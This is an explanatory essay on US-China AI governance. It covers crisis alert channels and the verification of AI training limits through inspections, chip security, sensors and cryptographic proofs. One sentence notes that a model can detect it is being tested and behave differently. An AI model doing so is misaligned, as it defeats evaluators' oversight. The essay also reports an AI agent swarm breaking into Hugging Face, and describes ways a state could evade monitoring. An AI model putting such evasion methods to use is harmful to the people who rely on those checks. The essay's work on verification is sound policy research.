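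It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the exchange promised for November or the delegations were to meet separately. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected these restrictions to test the improved relationship.

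### What would trigger an alert, and who would answer

Neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information an alert should contain. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers around the world share models. Bessent's September proposal covered threats to national security, and American officials could have argued that an attack on a private company did not qualify. Chinese officials might have disagreed, since many Chinese developers distribute their models on Hugging Face.

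Other cases are just as uncertain:

- A developer discovers a dangerous ability in a model that it has not released.
- Criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital.
- A military drone malfunctions near the other side's ships. The two governments also plan a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), so officials would need to know which line to use.

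The governments have not publicly named the offices that would send and receive alerts. The Treasury has led for the United States, but it does not run AI models or military operations. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, pointed out that the companies that would usually know about an incident first have no part in the system. A government that relied on reports under New York's 72-hour rule could alert its rival three days late.

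These details determine how much an alert is worth. Suppose an AI system attacks a country's power grid, and officials there think there is a 30% chance that a rival government did it on purpose. The rival calls to say it was an accident. A government would make that call in 95% of real accidents, but also in 60% of deliberate attacks, because an attacker can lie. The probability that the attack was deliberate is then

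(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.21.

The call reduces the probability of guilt only from 30% to 21%. Suppose instead that the countries had agreed in advance to send technical records that an innocent government could produce 80% of the time and a guilty one could fake only 10% of the time. If the records arrive, the probability falls from 30% to 5%.

Silence would have the opposite effect. If officials expect a call and none comes, the probability of a deliberate attack rises to 77% under the first set of numbers. An unreliable channel could therefore make a crisis worse if one side mistakes a bureaucratic delay for a sign of guilt.

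### Whether a habit of talking helps

Sceptics have good reason, based on past experience, to expect that China and the United States will not communicate in a crisis. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The telephone lines were working on both occasions. Harjani thinks the alert system would be easy to set up, but he doubts that the two sides will use it well and expects it to do little to reduce competition.

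Supporters reply that the United States and China need practice before anything serious happens. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires both sides only to recognise shared vulnerabilities, not to have "strategic mutual trust". He would start with named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. His colleague Xiao (2026) makes a similar case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, and finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without official talks while AI advanced so fast. Chinese experts quoted in AI Safety in China also suggest talks about terminology and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks.

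A Cold War agreement shows how officials can build such a habit. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact. Most of these launches were tests, so staff on both sides handled routine messages and learned what a normal one looked like. An AI equivalent could require a short notice whenever a developer reports an incident above an agreed level of damage, even if nobody suspects the other country.

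The sceptics are probably right that the channel will not slow the race, but it is not meant to. Its supporters have the better argument that it can help prevent accidents, provided the two governments use it regularly. The Geneva talks collapsed after one meeting, a warning that a change of president can stop such talks before they become routine.

### China's own institutions

China is also building an organisation that does not depend on American participation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with headquarters planned for Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, according to Brookings. A month earlier, at a summit of the American-led Pax Silica partnership, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement favouring a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

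The UN offers a forum that includes both powers. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, was open to all 193 member states, and an American adviser spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth. But the UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A 40-member scientific panel informs the dialogue, and the panel's leaders make no policy recommendations because they fear politicising the evidence.

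Chinese officials present the new organisation mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, and the American-led statement is about growth, so neither group is likely to start by restricting its own developers. The Chinese organisation could still affect safety if its members agreed on tests for the models they buy, because Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to pass those tests, whatever they had promised at home. American developers would have less reason to accept tests written in Shanghai, so a model might have to pass two sets of tests whose results nobody could compare.

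## Can one country check another's compliance?

Verification has to work even when the other government wants to hide something, unlike an alert channel, which works only if that government chooses to use it. The first step is to word the promise so that inspectors can check it. They cannot check whether a foreign company develops AI "responsibly", but they may be able to check how much computation it used.

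### From a promise to a checkable claim

Two governments might agree that no developer will carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations unless the model passes agreed tests. They would still have to define a run, because a developer could otherwise stop at 6 × 10²⁵ operations and continue the next month under another name. They would also have to choose the tests, the pass mark and the testers, and decide what happens to a model that fails.

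Proposals differ in how much they would restrict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban even new runs of that size.

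*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a milder rule that sets no upper limit on training runs but requires developers to declare large ones in advance and let monitors follow them. The rule is meant to warn each country of what the other is doing. Two governments that fear surprise might accept it, but a government that expects a short lead to become a permanent advantage would have little reason to.

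Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of even narrower claims: that a group of chips is only running finished models, that the model on those chips has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Amodo's examples concern chips that inspectors already know about. A limit on training is harder to check because it also covers chips they don't know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four checks:

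- The developer really did the work it declared.
- The declared models, data and code meet the rule.
- Nobody used the declared data centres for other large projects.
- Nobody has hidden data centres, or enough scattered chips to do the same job.

A country that wants to cheat has to evade only one of these checks, and it will choose the weakest. If the first three would each catch a violation 95% of the time, but inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the whole system has about a 20% chance of catching a country that hides one.

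Even perfect verification does not make a badly chosen rule effective. A model can pass every agreed test and still be dangerous if the tests miss a harmful ability, or if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers described three complementary approaches to checking claims about AI: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

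Oversight generally means giving people access, such as letting inspectors visit a data centre or letting evaluators test a model and read the developer's records. A proof is evidence that an outsider can check by calculation, such as a cryptographic record of which model produced an answer. Infrastructure means the chips, meters and buildings, which can record what a data centre does.

Checking compliance with the 10²⁶ limit would probably require all three methods. Evaluators could confirm that a model passed its tests, a cryptographic proof could confirm that the developer released that same model, and power meters could show whether the data centre did other work as well. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity, and that the two countries need further research and testing to find arrangements both would accept.

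Interest in verification extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong calls for outside tests that others can repeat and tamper-evident records of what a model did. The work is not a statement of Chinese government policy.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, group the available methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle perform all four checks on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

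| Layer | What it observes | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data a chip runs | Work on chips that the owner or manufacturer has tampered with | Early versions exist; secure ones may require new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Encrypted traffic, or traffic beyond the tap's reach | Pilots; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
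| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Undeclared work small enough to fall within the margin of error | Sensors are simple; the analysis is partly unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | A project with a small, loyal staff | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Well-rehearsed lies | Could start soon |
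| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked systems | Well-guarded projects | Already in use, though other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Security features in the chip would give the most precise information. Secure boot makes the chip start only with approved system software, which can record each job and sign the record with a key that the owner cannot read. But the owner has the chip in its own building and can attack it for as long as it likes. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device. If existing chips prove too insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, or the United States would have to trust chips designed by Huawei.

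Separate taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to existing chips. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the developer declared. If the chips used far more power than the declared work needed, they were probably doing undeclared work too. Precise readings might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

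The human layers of verification work better when more people have to keep the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. A state could run a secret project with fewer people, especially as AI takes over more of the research. Its employees might also fear prison if they talked to foreigners. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between staff and inspectors, so that a government cannot quietly block reports.

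Several imperfect layers can add up to a good system if they fail independently. Three layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

But a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the two would often fail together, and the true figure would be lower.

### How long the tools would take to build

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they examined needed years of research.

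Those two years have now passed. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported that no AI verification technology was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide worked on the technical side. The estimate may still have been right, because it depended on somebody making the effort. Baker and colleagues could identify only $4.1 million in grants for such add-on devices in 2024. Experimenting on hardware is also expensive, because a full rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million.

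An agreement in the next few months could therefore use only the human layers and simple inspections. Add-on devices might follow within about two years of a serious programme, and secure chips later still, because manufacturers would have to redesign their chips and developers would have to buy the new ones.

### A large training run in numbers

Computing power is one of the most promising things to verify, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), because frontier AI cannot do without it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes

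10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A single building of this kind would be hard to hide from satellites, electricity companies and the people who built it.

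A cheating country could make the training run harder to notice by taking longer or dividing the work. Over a full year, it would need only about 7,900 chips. It could also spread 32,000 chips over seven sites of about 5,000 each and train across all of them, though less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret buildings. The records would have to be good, because 32,000 chips is only about 2% of the H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024.

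Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips on a complete list are breaking the rule, and inspectors pick 300 at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

Three hundred inspections work almost as well for a million chips as for 100,000. But 1% of a million chips is 10,000, enough to complete the run in about 290 days. Inspectors would have to draw a new sample several times a year to catch the run before it finished.

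The result also depends on what inspectors can see:

| Situation | Chance that 300 inspections find a violation |
|---|---|
| 1% of chips break the rule, and inspectors always notice | 95% |
| 1% break it, but inspectors notice only half the time | 78% |
| 0.1% break it, and inspectors always notice | 26% |
| The offending chips are missing from the list | 0% |

The completeness of the list matters most, which is why the search for hidden chips is likely to be the weakest of the four checks. Surprise matters too, because an owner with a day's notice could switch its chips to permitted work. Inspections must also avoid false accusations. If they wrongly flag 1% of compliant chips, inspecting 300 chips in a compliant country has a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

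### Why training size is a fading measure

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table applies the two extremes to a model that takes 32,000 chips and 90 days to train today.

| | Requirement falls 3-fold a year | Requirement falls 60-fold a year |
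|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 chips | 32,000 chips |
| After one year | 11,000 chips | 540 chips |
| After two years | 3,600 chips | 9 chips |

After two years, inspectors would still have a sizeable target at the slower rate, but at the faster rate it would fit in a cupboard. Because the range is so wide, governments also could not know in advance how often to lower the limit. *The Closing Window* warns that governments would probably lose control altogether if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

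Developers can also make a model more capable after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several methods, including letting a model reason for longer, generating many answers and keeping the best, and giving it software that lets it act as an agent. A model trained below a legal limit could therefore perform like one trained above it. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or adapt an existing model to a new task. Adaptation typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

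A limit on training can still give governments time. Baker and colleagues want verification to show governments what the newest models can do before weaker actors can build them, giving them time to prepare defences. They do not expect it to keep a particular ability out of reach forever. Daley likewise defends training size as a temporary warning sign, because a large run leaves evidence before the model is finished.

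*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause could last. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumes work needs less time to reach the frontier at which development stopped, leaving others less time to respond. In the model, verified safety research by both countries extends the agreement to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The figures depend on the assumptions, but cheaper monitoring would help in any version of the model, because countries have to gain more from cooperating than they spend on checking.

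### What nuclear inspectors could measure

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with nuclear treaties while they were enemies. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked similar in its canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell the two apart without opening the missile, by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off.

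*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can agree on a neutron count but have no accepted way to examine a neural network and conclude that it is safe. This objection is convincing for rules about how a model behaves, but less so for rules about computation, since chips and electricity are as physical as missiles. Inspectors still need equipment to check computation because, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is calculating.

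Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that the International Atomic Energy Agency missed, even though it regularly inspected the country's declared nuclear material. Governments later gave the agency wider access, but it still relies partly on tips from national intelligence services. Inspectors of declared data centres could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

Even with good measurements, a government still has to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, but the Soviets offered three. Daley observes that neither number came from science. The two countries failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left underground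 tests legal.

Opponents of a test ban also argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but hard to do secretly. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly present every imaginable way of hiding chips as proof that verification is hopeless.

Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), nevertheless concludes that with enough preparation, AI verification could be about as manageable as nuclear verification was. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly. Nuclear history gives some reason to start early, since an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that later became part of the 1996 test ban treaty.

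### What inspection would expose

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to detect cheating can also help an enemy win a war. Daley applies their argument to AI. An inspector checking whether a data centre exceeded a training limit might ask how many chips it has, how they are connected and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, which sites serve its military, and how its best laboratory trains models.

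Governments have good reason to worry that inspections could be used for spying. In the 1990s, American intelligence services used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

In the restraint game, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each developer and a mutual race is worth 2. If a country loses 1 because inspection exposes its secrets, an agreement is still worth 3. If it loses 2.5, the agreement is worth only 1.5, which is less than a mutual race, so the country should refuse it even if it is certain that the other side will comply. More thorough inspection lowers the chance of being cheated but increases the loss from exposed secrets.

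Some technologies allow a better trade-off than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI data centre has some features of both. It is large and uses a lot of electricity, but the same chips may serve commercial customers and intelligence agencies on the same day.

Daley fears that better technology could make agreement harder. AI that finds secret training runs in power data can also find military secrets there. A country that realises this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to demand more access. This danger is plausible, though satellites and intelligence agencies will collect much of the same information even if a country refuses inspection.

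### Confirming compliance without revealing the model

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector needs to know that a warhead is real before a country gets credit for dismantling it, but must not learn its design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes detailed measurements and hides them from the inspector. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method that records only a few neutron counts instead of a full spectrum.

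Researchers have proposed several equivalents for AI. One is the **zero-knowledge proof**, which lets a developer convince an outsider that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that the outsider will probably accept a true statement from an honest party and has only a small chance of accepting a false one from a dishonest party. Such a proof could show that a developer followed an agreed procedure in one training run, but not that the developer has no other chips.

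**Confidential computing** lets an inspector test a model inside a protected part of a chip without either side seeing the other's data. The developer and the inspector first examine the program that will run the tests. The developer then supplies an encrypted model, the inspector supplies encrypted tests, and the chip runs the program and signs the result. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this approach, and describes it as ready for wider use. That may be true for a company and a friendly government, but a hostile state would put far more effort into breaking the chip's protections.

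A **trusted cluster** relies more on locks and guards. Baker and colleagues describe a small data centre that both countries help to secure:

1. The inspecting country provides the computers, so that it can trust their results.
2. The developer brings in its code, data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the training at random and run them again, to see whether they get roughly the same model.
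4. The inspected country's guards control everything that leaves the building, so that little more than the final answer gets out.

A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter contains 16 trillion bits, and a pass-or-fail answer contains one, so the inspector could not steal the model through the answers. Smaller secrets are harder to protect. Daley notes that a long series of answers could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and that a rival could store the answers and analyse them later with better AI.

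IFP also describes a trusted AI system that would inspect secret data, report whether the developer broke the rule and then erase its own memory. The system could answer more complicated questions than a fixed test. But both countries would have to trust the inspecting model, and they have not yet agreed on how to evaluate ordinary models.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Government institutes already test models together. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. An international network of institutes also ran joint exercises, first on Meta's Llama 3.1 and later on AI agents and models answering in several languages. The network's main aim was to find out whether testers in different countries could get comparable results, not to certify the models.

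These tests help with only one of the four checks, whether a declared model has the required properties. The institutes relied on access that companies gave them or on models anyone could download, and they had no power to search for other models. China was not a founding member of the network. Allies can use such tests to improve their methods, but the US government cannot use them to learn what a laboratory in Beijing is training.

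Evaluators inside companies can see more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

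OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Evaluators with this kind of access might notice if a company skipped a test or trained a model it had not declared, and they are better placed to do so than an outsider who reads a safety framework. But six people cannot watch everything in a company of Anthropic's size, and both arrangements depend on the company's continued consent. The evaluators also have no way to find chips that belong to somebody else. China would have more reason to believe the reports if it could send its own evaluators.

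Mutual inspection is hard to arrange even between companies in the same city. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025. According to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models again in 2026 but did not reach a deal.

Hardware for checking compliance is still in small pilots. Amodo is building a system that taps the network traffic of one rack of Nvidia chips and repeats parts of the computation elsewhere. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures. Publishing failures helps engineers fix them and lets both countries judge the tools, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification research could also guide evaders.

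### Could governments rely on it?

Sceptics can point out that the technical tools are unfinished, that the limits they would check are becoming less meaningful, and that no government has agreed to the access they require. Some uses of AI may be impossible to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which an army is unlikely to let a rival take apart.

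Advocates reply that governments can make up for missing technology with more access. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even if countries needed them very soon, provided leaders wanted them enough to admit inspectors. The Oxford report also considers large data centres a workable target for verification. It proposes installing special-purpose verification hardware in them and building a data centre that both sides have checked, where they could examine sensitive data.

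The advocates have the better case on large training runs over the next few years, and the sceptics on almost everything else. Counting chips, monitoring power use and interviewing staff could make it risky to hide a run that needs 32,000 chips. None of these methods would reliably reveal a small team improving an algorithm, and none can establish that a model is safe. An agreement that covered only large runs would still allow some dangerous work, and would allow more of it each year.

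*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed plans for international agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. IFP proposes a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to coordinate test sites, a demonstration data centre and a contest funded by philanthropists. Teams would win prizes for breaking mock agreements undetected or for catching teams that do. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign chips now, because a deal might come before the other tools are ready.

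In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports no clear consensus in the field on whether finished verification tools would persuade governments to use them. But Cankaya argues that leaders treat an AI race as inevitable partly because they have no reliable way to check on each other. IFP says that with today's tools, a reliable agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Governments might refuse both, even if they would accept a narrow limit on the most dangerous work.
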